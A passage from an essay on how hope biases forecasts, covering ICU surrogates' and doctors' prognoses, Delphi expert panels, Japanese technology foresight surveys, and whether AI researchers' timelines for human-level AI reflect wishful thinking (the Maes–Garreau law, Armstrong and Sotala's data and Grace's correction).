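| Misunderstood the doctor's view | 38 | 52 |
| Misunderstood it and also disagreed | 65 | 49 |
| Knew the doctor's view and disagreed | 7 | 7 |
| Answer missing | 12 | 1 |
| Total | 122 | 109 |

Very few surrogates knew exactly what the doctor thought and rejected it. In the 2016 study, 103 of the 110 with complete answers had misjudged the doctor's view to some extent, and 72 held a view different from the one they attributed to the doctor. Many surrogates fell into both groups, partly because any difference counted, however small. A daughter who guessed 35% when the doctor had said 30% would count as having misunderstood. One in five surrogates also did not recall any conversation about the prognosis, so some had nothing to misunderstand.

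The table does not separate innocent errors from wishful ones. The relatives in Zier's study misread plain numbers in a hopeful direction, so hope may explain some of the misunderstandings. And a surrogate who knowingly disagrees with a doctor may have good reasons. Kiker, Rutz Voumard and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Discordance Between Physicians and Family Members Regarding Prognosis*, found the same mixture of misunderstanding and disagreement among the families of 193 patients with severe brain injuries. In that study, 61% of the forecasts were discordant.

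### Whose estimates were better

Doctors were more accurate than the relatives acting as surrogate decision-makers. In 2016, White and colleagues measured accuracy with the C statistic, which is the chance that a forecaster gave a randomly chosen survivor a higher estimate of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Doctors scored 0.83 and surrogates 0.74, a gap larger than chance would explain, though surrogates still did far better than guesswork. *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers* also found that every group of doctors outperformed surrogates, whose accuracy depended on how the researchers framed the question.

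The C statistic measures only how well people rank patients, so it cannot show whether they are overoptimistic. Raising every surrogate's estimate by 20 points would leave the ranking, and therefore the score, unchanged. The 2019 study allows a rough check. Among its 109 optimistic surrogates, the average estimate was 86%, against 48% from the same patients' doctors. The published counts imply that 64 of those 109 patients, or 59%, left hospital alive. The surrogates' estimates were therefore about 27 points too high on average, and the doctors' about 11 points too low. The doctors' error may come from how these cases were chosen, because selecting cases where the surrogate's estimate was far above the doctor's selects for unusually pessimistic doctors as well as unusually hopeful relatives.

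Unlike a card draw, a patient's outcome also depends partly on the people forecasting it. In the 2016 study, 66 of the 75 patients who died in hospital died after doctors withdrew life support, and doctors are more likely to suggest withdrawal when they expect a patient to die. Some of their forecasts could therefore have been self-fulfilling. White and colleagues' 2019 paper cites evidence that a doctor's poor prognosis also predicts outcomes among patients who died on full life support, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

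Doctors are not always more pessimistic than patients' families. Douglas, Daly and Lipson (2017), in *Differences in Predictions for Survival and Expectations for Goals of Care*, asked 264 relatives and 54 doctors whether intensive care patients would be alive three months after leaving hospital. Both groups expected fewer deaths than occurred.

### How long doctors expect dying patients to live

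The best-known evidence that doctors are too hopeful comes from a study of hospice patients. Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, asked 343 doctors who were referring 468 patients to hospice programmes in Chicago how long each patient would live. Half the patients died within 24 days. The predictions were accurate for 20% of patients. A post on KevinMD (2012), a medical blog, reports that 63% of the predictions were too long, which leaves 17% that were too short.

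*Doctors overestimate survival times for terminal patients* (UChicago Medicine, 2000) reports that doctors on average predicted that patients would live 5.3 times longer than they did. That figure overstates the bias because it averages ratios. If a doctor predicts 40 days for a patient who lives 10, and 10 days for a patient who lives 40, her errors balance, but the ratios of predicted to actual survival are 4 and 0.25, which average 2.1. The medians are a better guide. The median prediction was 77 days and median survival was 24 days, so the typical prediction was about three times as long as typical survival.

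Christakis and Lamont found that doctors' prognoses were less accurate the longer they had known the patient and the more recently the two had been in contact. The most experienced quarter of doctors were the most accurate. Christakis and Lamont suggested that "disinterested doctors" may give better prognoses. If so, the woman on dialysis might benefit from asking a kidney specialist who has never met her for a second opinion.

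Attachment is a plausible reason, because a doctor who has treated someone for years presumably wants that person to live. But patients were not randomly assigned to familiar or unfamiliar doctors. A doctor who has known a patient for years may also remember them in better health and adjust too little, which would lengthen the estimate even if hope had no effect. Lower accuracy also does not by itself show optimism, since a less accurate doctor can err in either direction.

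Later work shows that the optimism is common but not universal. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* compares predicted and actual survival across 17 studies with 4,511 estimates. Thirteen of the comparisons showed overestimates, but five showed underestimates, which a general wish for patients to live would not produce. In the largest underestimate, the clinicians' median prediction was 25 days and the patients' median survival was 111. In the largest overestimate, they predicted 219 days and the patients lived 126.

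Clinicians predict survival more accurately when they only have to choose a broad range. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* covers 1,833 people with incurable cancer. Doctors and nurses who agreed on a joint forecast of days, weeks or months were right 62% of the time. When doctors predicted death within a week, they were right 77% of the time, but they predicted only 37% of the deaths that happened within a week. They may have missed the others because they were optimistic, or because they were reluctant to say death was imminent unless they were nearly certain.

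The form of the question may matter here, as it did for the students who named the card they wanted but gave realistic odds. A commentary on CancerNetwork describes SUPPORT, a large American study in which doctors estimated the probability that seriously ill patients would survive two and six months. Compared with a statistical model, their six-month estimates were not evidently too high or too low overall. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) in effect asked cancer specialists to imagine about 100 people like the patient and estimate how long the longest-lived 10%, 50% and 90% would survive.

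The answers served as best-case, typical and worst-case forecasts, and they were well calibrated. For example, 10% of the patients died sooner than the worst-case forecast. These doctors and patients differed from those in Chicago, so the comparison cannot prove that the question caused the difference in results. Still, asking about similar patients directs a doctor's attention to past outcomes rather than to the patient in the room.

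### Good and bad predictions for a new knee

Patients can also be selective about forecasts of their own recovery. In *How outcome prediction could affect patient decision making in knee replacements*, Barlow, Scott and colleagues (2016) showed people reports predicting their pain and movement after surgery, which everyone knew were made up. Twelve people who had already had a knee replaced took part in focus groups, and ten who were waiting for the operation or considering it gave interviews.

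People tended to accept a good prediction and discount a poor one, much as voters moved further towards welcome polls. One person, asked about a good report, said of the doctor, "I'd believe him because I wanted to". Another expected to beat a poor prediction because he was "a pretty healthy guy". A third, whose friend was delighted with her new knee, said that after a bad report she would have expected a result somewhere between the report and her friend's experience. Her answer is less obviously wishful, since a neutral judge might also combine conflicting evidence.

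These interviews illustrate the pattern but cannot measure it. People were telling an interviewer, who was training as an orthopaedic surgeon, how they would react to a report they had not received. Everyone still considering surgery said the information would change their expectations, which is a reason not to exaggerate their resistance to bad news.

Some doubt about such predictions is sensible. *To Implement or Not to Implement* describes a statistical model that predicts how much pain relief a patient with knee osteoarthritis will get from education and exercise. Its forecasts miss by more than 15 points on a 100-point scale 42% of the time, while quoting every patient the average improvement misses by that much 49% of the time. But a patient who knows this should distrust an encouraging forecast as much as a discouraging one.

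### Stating a hope and believing it

A relative may have better grounds for hope than the doctor realises. Of the 71 optimistic surrogates whom White and colleagues interviewed in 2016, 24 said that the patient had strengths the doctor did not know about. One pointed out that the patient had recovered well from earlier illnesses, which is relevant evidence. But relatives ranked the patients less well than doctors did, which suggests that such knowledge is not both common and reliable. Relatives might still know something that would improve a doctor's estimate, and combining the two estimates would test this.

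Private knowledge about a patient should also make some surrogates more pessimistic than the doctor. Some were, because they knew that the patient had been frail for years or had lost the will to live. But optimists outnumbered pessimists by four to one. Private knowledge is unlikely to explain such a large imbalance unless doctors were generally too pessimistic, which the 2019 figures do not rule out. Another 19 of the 71 gave religious reasons, such as a belief that God could heal a patient whom medicine could not.

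The most common reason, which 34 of them gave, was a need to stay hopeful for the patient's sake or their own. One feared that "if I circle 50%, then it may come true", and felt that such an answer would withhold positive energy from a sick father. People who answer for this reason are showing loyalty more than making a forecast. White and colleagues found no significant link between surrogates' optimism and survival in their 2019 study, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. Some of the pessimists were also managing their feelings, by preparing themselves for a death.

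Alex Smith, writing on GeriPal, a geriatrics and palliative care blog, objects that a single number cannot capture this state of mind. Families may hope for survival most of the time and still recognise at some level that the patient is dying. *The Primary Reasons People Participate in Maternal‐Fetal Phase I Clinical Trials* similarly reports that families who joined early trials of treatments given before birth described hoping for outcomes they knew were unlikely.

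Smith's objection probably applies to some relatives, but not to the seven in Zier's study who were surprised to learn how optimistic their readings had been, since they had not been putting on a brave face. In the 2019 study, patients who died spent an average of 6.5 more days on life support if their surrogate had been optimistic. This suggests that the optimism was sincere and influenced the surrogates' decisions, though loyalty could also delay a decision to withdraw treatment, and a person who cannot bear to make that decision may become optimistic to avoid it.

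Smith and White disagree about how doctors should respond to a family's optimism. Smith worries that undermining it could harm the family and damage their relationship with the doctors, so he would support it while preparing them for a death. White told UPMC, his university's medical centre, that hope is not bad in itself but becomes a problem when it leads to more invasive treatment of dying patients. Asking relatives separately what they hope for and what they expect would help to settle whether Smith or White is right about a given family. Relatives might also find it easier to give a low estimate of the patient's chances after stating a hope.

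### Different ways of giving a prognosis

Lee Char, Evans and colleagues found in 2010 that giving a prognosis as a number instead of in words made no significant difference to how surrogates interpreted it or to their own estimates. They showed 169 surrogates a video of a doctor talking to an imaginary patient's family. The doctor gave the patient a "10% chance of surviving" in one version and called survival "very unlikely" in the other. On average, surrogates took the doctor to mean 17% in the first version and 16% in the second, while their own estimates were 22% and 26%. Among those who heard the number, the average estimate was 12 percentage points above the doctor's figure. About 7 of those points came from misunderstanding the doctor and 5 from disagreeing.

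Avoiding a question about prognosis has a clearer effect. *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis* reports a randomised online trial in which relatives of people with chronic lung disease watched a family member ask an intensive care doctor what was most likely to happen. Viewers thought the doctor was more optimistic when the doctor answered indirectly, or turned the conversation to the patient's goals, than when the answer was direct. Turning to the patient's goals also raised viewers' own estimates of the prognosis. Whatever the doctor said, about three-quarters of viewers were more hopeful than they believed the doctor to be. A direct answer can therefore correct people's impression of what the doctor believes, but most will still be more hopeful than they think the doctor is.

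Longer conversations may help those whose views differ most from the doctor's at the start. *Shared Decision-Making Communication and Prognostic Misunderstanding in the ICU* covers 137 family meetings in intensive care. Meetings in which doctors involved the family more fully in the decision did not reduce misunderstanding overall, but they were associated with less misunderstanding among surrogates who had seriously misunderstood the prognosis beforehand. The researchers did not assign the style of meeting at random, and a result found in only one subgroup needs to be replicated. White recommends that doctors ask why a family's estimate differs from theirs, and says in *Conflicts on Prognosis Occur Over Half the Time* that the doctor sometimes changes the estimate as a result.

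Broader support programmes have had modest effects. *Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults* pooled 13 randomised trials with 10,453 patients. Among patients who died, the programmes shortened time in intensive care by about two days. They did not change how many patients died, and their effects on the surrogates were inconsistent.

Relatives may not realise that they need such help. *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication* (2025) surveyed 325 surrogates and 351 doctors. It found that 88% of the surrogates rated their own understanding as good or excellent, while 76% of the doctors rated surrogates' understanding as fair or worse. The survey did not test understanding, so the doctors may have been too harsh. But a relative who hears "5%", takes it to mean 15% and feels sure they understood has no reason to ask the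 doctor to repeat it.

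## Expert panels on future technology

Forecasts such as "laboratory kidneys will reach hospitals in ten years" often come from a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see the group's anonymous answers between rounds. The experts know far more about the subject than a patient does, but many have spent their careers on the technology and want it to succeed. They may also wait decades to learn how wrong their forecasts were, whereas the Chicago doctors could usually learn within weeks how wrong they had been about a dying patient.

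### How a panel produces a forecast

Suppose a health ministry wants a forecast about lab-grown kidneys. The organisers first write a statement clear enough to judge, such as "By 2036, hospitals in at least five countries transplant kidneys grown from patients' own cells". They then recruit a panel, perhaps of cell biologists, surgeons, regulators and manufacturers. Each member privately gives the statement a probability and writes down reasons for and against it.

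The organisers show everyone the group's average and the unsigned comments, and each member may then change her answer. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous member. The organisers repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the average of the final answers as the group's judgement. Some panels forecast a year instead of a probability. Japan's national surveys, for example, report the median, the year by which half the experts expect the technology to have arrived.

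Organisers traditionally also ask how desirable each development would be and how much it would matter, according to *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* (Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues, 2021). The guide is based on a survey of 110 experts about the pandemic's effects on European football. A ministry might use the answers to pay for research on something the panel wants but thinks unlikely, and to take precautions against something the panel fears and thinks likely. The desirability ratings also let researchers check whether experts tend to expect what they want.

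### Higher probabilities for wanted developments

Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, tested for this bias using data from six Delphi studies. Participants rated desirable developments as more probable than neutral ones, and undesirable developments as less probable. The bias shrank over the rounds but did not always disappear.

Averaging many answers reduces errors that differ from one expert to the next, but it cannot remove an error caused by a hope that everyone shares. Before the 2024 election, Democrats and Republicans erred in opposite directions, so their errors cancelled out. A panel of kidney researchers has no members who hope the kidneys will fail, so it lacks opposite errors to offset those of members who hope they will work. Ecken and colleagues warn that decisions based on a panel may be worse when its members strongly hope for the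 same outcome.

The bias shrinks over the rounds, but this does not necessarily make the forecast more accurate. Suppose an enthusiast says 70% and a sceptic says 30%. After seeing the average, they move to 55% and 45%. Their hopes now make less difference to their answers, but the average is still 50%. Winkler and Moser (2016), in *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, discuss both desirability bias and the bandwagon effect. A panel could show less desirability bias because its members are drifting towards the majority. Answering again may itself improve accuracy. In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting*, people forecast economic and political events in Delphi-like groups, and accuracy improved even among those who received no feedback.

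These correlations don't establish that hope raised the panels' estimates. A sensible panel might well give wanted developments higher probabilities, because researchers work towards those, such as growing kidneys, and not towards unwanted ones, such as a rise in kidney disease. A surgeon may also be both keen on a treatment and confident in it because she has seen promising results in animals.

### Correcting a forecast for hope

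Ecken and colleagues propose a way to estimate how much desirability has affected a panel's results. After the survey ends, researchers adjust each expert's probability estimate according to how desirable that expert rated the development.

Suppose that, across all the panel's topics, forecast probabilities tend to be 6 percentage points higher for each extra point of desirability on a five-point scale. The researchers would then subtract 6 percentage points from a forecast for each point its desirability rating is above 3, the neutral rating, and add 6 for each point below.

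| Panel member | Desirability | Stated probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 5 | 60% | 48% |
| Biologist | 4 | 45% | 39% |
| Insurer | 3 | 30% | 30% |
| Average | | 45% | 39% |

The correction assumes that the whole link between desirability and probability is a mistake. If the surgeon is keen because of the animal results, the correction removes some justified confidence. If half of the link is justified, the right correction for her is 6 points rather than 12, but the survey doesn't show how much of it is justified. The insurer's forecast stays the same because he has no strong wish, though he may be neutral only because he knows little about the subject.

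The corrected figure is therefore more useful alongside the original than as a replacement for it. If the ministry would fund the research at either 45% or 39%, it does not need to work out how much of the panel's confidence came from hope. Ecken and colleagues also present the correction as a complement to the usual results. Beiderbeck and colleagues tried the correction on their football survey and found it laborious. They recommend simpler checks, such as correlating desirability with probability, but these have the same weakness.

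### The most knowledgeable were the most optimistic

Panel organisers often ask members to rate their own knowledge of each topic, and may give most weight to those who claim the most. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, examined this practice using a German technology panel from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. He concluded that self-rating is a reasonable way to choose experts, but that those who rate themselves highest tend to be too optimistic. Optimism rose with claimed knowledge, and among the experts with the highest self-ratings, those working in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration.

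Tichy gives two reasons. The first is involvement, since people who work on a technology are attached to it and their careers or companies may depend on it. The second is that specialists underestimate how hard it is to turn an invention into a working product and get people to use it. A biologist may know how to grow kidney tissue but have little idea how long regulators will take to approve it or whether insurers will pay for it. Only the first reason involves hope, because a specialist could underestimate these difficulties even if she didn't care whether the technology succeeded.

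The optimism was strongest for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones. This fits the second reason fairly well, because a new way of running a hospital depends more on whether thousands of people change their habits than on a scientific discovery. It is harder to explain if the top experts were simply better informed, because special knowledge would presumably matter most for pioneering technologies.

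Still, the top experts may not have been wrong. According to *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003), the Austrian exercise normally looked 15 years ahead, so most of the outcomes were not yet known when Tichy wrote. He could compare specialists with other panel members, but the others might have been too pessimistic. The exercise also aimed to identify Austrian strengths in research with "sustained future potential", so an expert who hoped for funding had a reason to praise her own field, whatever she believed.

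If Tichy is right, organisers have to choose between more knowledgeable panels and more detached ones, and people who survey AI researchers about AI face the same trade-off. Christakis and Lamont's suggestion that "disinterested doctors" may give better prognoses raises the same issue, but a disinterested doctor still has medical training. A panel could lose much more knowledge by replacing specialists with people who have no stake in a technology.

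Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, give some idea of that loss. They asked 127 professional economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of a large experiment on education policy. The households were far less accurate, both on the average outcomes and on the effects of the policy. People who reasoned more carefully tended to predict better, but the households still did much worse than the economists. However, the economists were predicting the results of a single experiment, and most probably had less at stake in them than a kidney researcher has in laboratory kidneys. The study therefore shows that knowledge helps forecasters, but it provides little evidence of how much attachment to an outcome harms their accuracy.

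Tichy recommends panels that mix top specialists with less specialised experts from different kinds of employer, which is partly why he prefers Delphi surveys to small groups of specialists. The mixture is most useful if the organisers report each group's answers separately. If biologists say 60% and regulators say 35%, the average of about 48% hides a disagreement that the written comments might explain. Beiderbeck and colleagues advise at least 15 to 20 people per group for such comparisons.

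### Remote work in 2021 and 2030

Hope may affect forecasts of the distant future more, because people know less about it and don't expect their answers to be checked soon. *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?* (Kauffeld, Tartler and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence. The researchers collected 460 people's views on the risks and opportunities of working from home during the pandemic, then used these and a series of workshops to write 35 scenarios. In 2021, they asked 108 people who worked at least partly from home to rate how desirable each scenario was, from −3 to 3. The participants also rated how common each scenario already was and how common it would be in 2030, both from 0 to 100%. The researchers treat the last two ratings as probabilities.

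Desirability correlated at .33 with the ratings for 2021 and at .43 with those for 2030, a modest increase. The average ratings of the scenarios, some of which are in the table, show a more striking change.

| Scenario | Desirability | Common in 2021 | Expected in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps to run virtual meetings | 0.9 | 6% | 56% |
| Virtual meetings feel almost like live ones | 1.3 | 16% | 62% |
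| An algorithm evaluates employees' work | −2.2 | 12% | 40% |
| Software records screens and takes webcam photos | −2.9 | 8% | 27% |
| Remote work overloads people | −2.7 | 57% | 50% |
| Average of the 19 desirable scenarios | | 35% | 67% |
| Average of the 16 undesirable scenarios | | 35% | 47% |

On average, people thought the desirable and undesirable scenarios were equally common in 2021, but expected them to be 20 points apart in 2030. This is consistent with hope influencing forecasts more than descriptions of the present.

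But the two sets of scenarios differ in more than desirability. Many of the desirable ones describe new technology or new ways of organising work, which had plenty of room to spread. Many of the undesirable ones describe side effects of remote work, such as overload, which were already common and which employers had some reason to reduce. It is fairer to compare only the scenarios about new technology. People expected the unwelcome technologies to spread too, but less than the welcome ones. That could still be a reasonable forecast, since employers may find it easier to introduce tools that their staff like.

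The correlation for 2021 also casts some doubt on the idea that the distance of the future is responsible, because an estimate of how common flexible hours are today is not a forecast. Someone whose employer allows flexible hours may both like them and think they are common, and will probably start from that impression when thinking about 2030. Part of the 2030 correlation may therefore carry over from the 2021 one.

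Comparing the present with one future year cannot show whether hope has more influence on forecasts for more distant dates. Researchers would need to ask people about several dates, perhaps 2027, 2030 and 2050. If distance matters, the link between desirability and the forecasts should be stronger for each later date. Researchers can at least check the 2030 forecasts by asking similar workers that year how common each scenario has become. If the desirable and undesirable scenarios are still equally common, the people who answered in 2021 were too hopeful.

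### Japanese panels and what happened next

Japan has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971, so many of the forecasts are old enough to check. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports on an assessment of the first five surveys, which contained more than 4,000 topics. Groups of experts judged that about 70% of the topics had come about at least in part.

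Most of the forecasts counted as successes were only partly realised. In the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), 28% of the first survey's topics had been fully realised after roughly 20 years. For the fifth survey, only 10% had been fully realised and another 58% partly. In *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), the institute checked 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, and again found that about 70% had been fully or partly realised. A topic could count as partly realised if its wording was vague and something like it had happened.

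A success rate of 70% or 10% does not show whether the experts were too optimistic, because it does not measure whether technologies arrived later than predicted. Yokoo explains that the assessors did not compare predicted years with actual ones because it was sometimes difficult to say exactly when a technology had arrived. A service that experts expected in 1987 but that appeared in 2005 would count as a success.

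Some of Yokoo's examples look overoptimistic. The fifth survey, published in 1992, forecast an HIV vaccine in 2003 and treatments to stop cancers from spreading in 2007. The date for the cancer treatments has moved later with every survey, and the ninth forecast general clinical use by 2032. Experts have also been too pessimistic. In the sixth survey, which they answered shortly before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, they did not expect livestock to be cloned from body cells until 2015. Hope would not easily explain this error, which Yokoo attributes to the use of a median, which hides the few experts who see a breakthrough coming.

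Yokoo also found that topics the panels had rated less important generally came about less often, though there were exceptions in information technology. If experts mostly rated a technology important because they wanted it, then the technologies they wanted were more likely to come about, and some of the link that Ecken and colleagues found between what experts want and what they expect is justified. But an expert can also rate a technology important because it is dangerous. The ratings may also have influenced what happened, if officials funded the topics that the panels called important.

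A better test would combine the panel's desirability ratings, its probabilities and the outcomes. Suppose a panel gives wanted developments an average probability of 60% and unwanted ones 40%. If 60% of the wanted developments and 40% of the unwanted ones then happen, the panel was right to expect more of what it wanted. If half of each happen, it overestimated the wanted developments and underestimated the unwanted ones. Researchers have rarely combined all three. *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* comes close. It reports how desirable people found their forecasts and how accurate the forecasts were, but the forecasts concerned economic and political events rather than long-range technology.

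### Reducing the bias during the survey

Correcting forecasts afterwards requires guessing how much of the experts' confidence came from hope, so it would be better to reduce the bias while they are answering. Beiderbeck and colleagues gave their football experts two arguments for and two against each statement, and asked them to add their own on both sides. They warned the experts about common biases and put the statements in random order. During the survey they showed only average answers, because further statistics might have created new biases. They also asked about the experts' general optimism and mood to help interpret the answers.

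The survey used all these measures together on a single panel, so it cannot show which ones worked. Giving experts the arguments on both sides seems the most promising. An expert who has overlooked the problem of mass-producing kidneys may lower her estimate when she reads about it, but one who already knows the objections and gives them too little weight may not change her mind. Warnings may help less, since urging people to be accurate barely reduced wishful predictions in the card experiments.

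The mix of members also affects how much the later rounds help. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude from a review of the research that changes of opinion in a group are most likely to be appropriate when its members differ and the group protects minority views. In a panel of only kidney researchers, the feedback may mostly reflect other members' enthusiasm. The woman on dialysis could therefore check whether the panel behind her ten-year forecast included anyone who would have to approve, manufacture or pay for the kidneys.

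## Whether people who want advanced AI expect it sooner

Researchers who want laboratory kidneys to succeed mostly stand to gain professionally, but some forecasters of advanced AI have hoped that it would save their lives. They expected the first superhuman AI to work out how to copy a human mind into a computer, and thought that a person copied this way might live forever. Someone who believes this has an unusually strong reason to want the technology soon, because she will gain nothing from it if it arrives after she dies.

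### Dates just before death

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed this hope among her colleagues and gave a talk about it in 1993. One of them, Rodney Brooks, later said that she had collected as many public predictions as she could find of when people would download their minds into computers, and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. The two matched for every predictor. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check the result.

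Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, retold the story in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) and generalised it into a law. He named it after Maes and Joel Garreau, a journalist who thought that people also tend to expect other plausible technologies within their own lifetimes. According to the Maes–Garreau law, most favourable predictions about future technology give a date within the predictor's lifetime.

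This is a weaker claim than Maes's. A 30-year-old who expects superhuman AI in ten years fits Kelly's law, whereas Maes reported dates close to the end of people's lives. Kelly's version could also hold without any wishful thinking. If most forecasters are middle-aged and think a technology is about 20 years away, most of their dates will fall within their lifetimes. Kelly collected the predictions he could find and reported that the predictor would live to see the event in half the cases, which is short of the "most" in his law even though he generously assumed that everyone lives to 100.

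Kelly also suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own deaths, so they picture a future they might live to see. If this is the reason, rather than a wish to live, people should predict dreaded technologies within their lifetimes as readily as welcome ones, whereas hope should lead them to predict only the welcome ones that soon.

### Age and the expected date

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the stronger version of the law, in which predicted dates cluster around the predictor's death. They used 257 statements about the future of AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered from writings since 1950. They defined human-level AI as a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a person's, and 95 of the statements gave some idea of when it would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single date. He took the midpoint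 if the predictor gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance if the predictor gave one. If someone had predicted only a system above or below human level, he used that date unchanged.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the predictor was likely to die for 55 predictions. Of those, 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the expected death, before or after it. An earlier version of the analysis, *AI timeline predictions*, found 6 out of 37 (16%). If people's dates were scattered evenly over the 60 years centred on their expected deaths, about 17%, or 9 of the 55, would fall in that ten-year window by chance. The 12 are therefore weak evidence at best that dates cluster around the predictor's expected death.

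In *The Maes-Garreau Law*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reports a different test on a later version of the same collection. If people expect AI at the end of their lives, older people should expect it sooner than younger people do. The table compares a forecaster who expects AI at the end of their life with one who always expects it in 20 years.

| Forecaster's age | 30 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
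|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects AI at her death, aged 80 | in 50 years | in 30 years | in 20 years | in 10 years |
| Always expects AI in 20 years | in 20 years | in 20 years | in 20 years | in 20 years |

If everyone followed the first rule exactly, age and waiting time would have a correlation of −1. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017. Older predictors expected AI slightly sooner, but age accounts for only about 0.03% of the variation in waiting times.

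The two forecasters in the table agree at 60, so a sample of people of similar ages cannot show which rule those people follow. This may have misled Maes. A 45-year-old who thinks that people will download their minds in 25 years has named the year she turns 70, even if she has never thought about her own death.

Both tests are good evidence that forecasters as a group do not place human-level AI at the end of their lives, but they cannot rule out that a minority do. Suppose that a quarter of forecasters follow the rule exactly, and that the rest give dates unrelated to their age. If ages typically vary by 15 years around the average, and the other forecasters' waiting times by 30 years around the same average wait, the correlation between age and waiting time would be only about −0.14. In a sample of 55, chance could easily turn that into −0.017.

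AI Impacts acknowledges that another influence could also mask the effect. Researchers who have watched several generations of promises fail may become more cautious with age, which would push their predicted dates later while their wish to live pushed them earlier. Human-level AI also would not in itself save anyone from dying. The law may still hold for predictions of mind downloading, the technology Maes asked about, but nobody has tested this on data that others can examine.

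AI Impacts counts the result as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly influence AI forecasts in general. This evidence is fairly weak, because the collection does not record what anyone wanted. Age serves as a proxy only for the wish to be alive when AI arrives. An enthusiast might want AI for the sake of science, for money, or to help someone on dialysis by speeding up kidney research. If such wishes made every enthusiast expect AI ten years too early, regardless of age, the correlation with age would still be zero.

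Armstrong and Sotala found that many predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away. One explanation they discuss is that a date in this range lets a researcher claim that her work will soon matter, with little risk of being proved wrong during her career. She would then be shading her forecast to help her reputation, and someone who dreads AI and studies its dangers has the same reason to do this as someone who longs for it.

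### A misread column in a spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked the same as other people's. If knowledge made no difference to the dates people gave, psychological influences such as hope would be a more plausible explanation of those dates. Grace (2016) explained the mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and both men accepted the correction.

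Armstrong and Sotala's published spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert, but it had columns for how people had reached their predictions, including one called "expert authority". As far as Grace could tell, this column marked experts who relied on their own intuition without giving further reasons, and non-experts who relied on what experts thought, so an expert who used a model or an argument would not be marked. Of the 95 predictions, 62 had the mark and 33 did not, exactly the numbers that Armstrong and Sotala had attributed to experts and non-experts.

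Some people were therefore in both groups. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks (who described Maes's talk) each had at least one prediction with the mark and one without it. Duplicates like these made up a little over a tenth of the data. Others were in the wrong group, such as the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, who was among the non-experts.

The mistake invalidates the comparison between experts and everyone else. It does not affect the test of the Maes–Garreau law, which used only the predictors' ages and predicted dates, or the findings that predictions disagree widely and that dates around 20 years away are popular. Armstrong and Sotala had accidentally compared predictions based on expert intuition with predictions that were not. Grace thinks it is unsurprising that the two sets were similar, because Kurzweil gives about the same date whether or not he mentions computer hardware.

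After learning of the error, Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them. He separated people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI meant to handle any intellectual task a person can, from other AI researchers.

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
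| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ considerably, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The people trying to build human-level AI expected it soonest, and those with no obvious stake in it expected it latest. This resembles what Tichy found among the specialists on technology panels. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, but so would people choosing to work on AI because they already expected it soon.

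### Who enters the field and who publishes a date

People who think human-level AI is near have more reason to work on it than people who think it is a century away. The field can therefore fill with people who expect it soon, even if no one's hopes have affected their judgement.

Suppose half of 1,000 computer science students expect human-level AI within 25 years, and 10% of that half go into AGI research, compared with 2% of the other half. The field gains 50 people from the first group and 10 from the second, so 83% of the new researchers expect human-level AI within 25 years, compared with 50% of the students.

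Who chooses to publish also affects which predictions reach a collection like Wang and Potter's. One reader of *AI timeline predictions* commented that people are more likely to think AI dates worth discussing in public if they expect AI soon, and suggested separating volunteered predictions from answers to conference surveys. If 40% of the 50 optimists publish a date and 10% of the other researchers do, the published record will contain 20 short forecasts and one long one. An opinion held by half of the students would then appear in 95% of publications without any of them having changed her mind.

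These numbers are invented, and real selection effects may be weaker. But the example shows why a gap like the one between AGI researchers and everyone else is not enough to establish desirability bias. A selection effect also does not make the forecasts wrong, since the students who joined may have done so because they understood the technology better than their classmates.

Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by asking students when they expect advanced AI, once before they choose a career and again some years later. If selection explains the gap, the future AGI researchers will already have given earlier dates than other students. If working on the technology makes people attached to it and the attachment distorts their judgement, their dates should become earlier after they join the field. New knowledge could also have this effect, so it would help to compare them with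 people who know as much but did not join.

Armstrong's comparison also covers only older predictions, which he and Sotala had analysed by 2012. More recent surveys avoid the publication filter by asking everyone they contact the same questions, although people can still decline to answer.

### Seventy-one statements about the next decade

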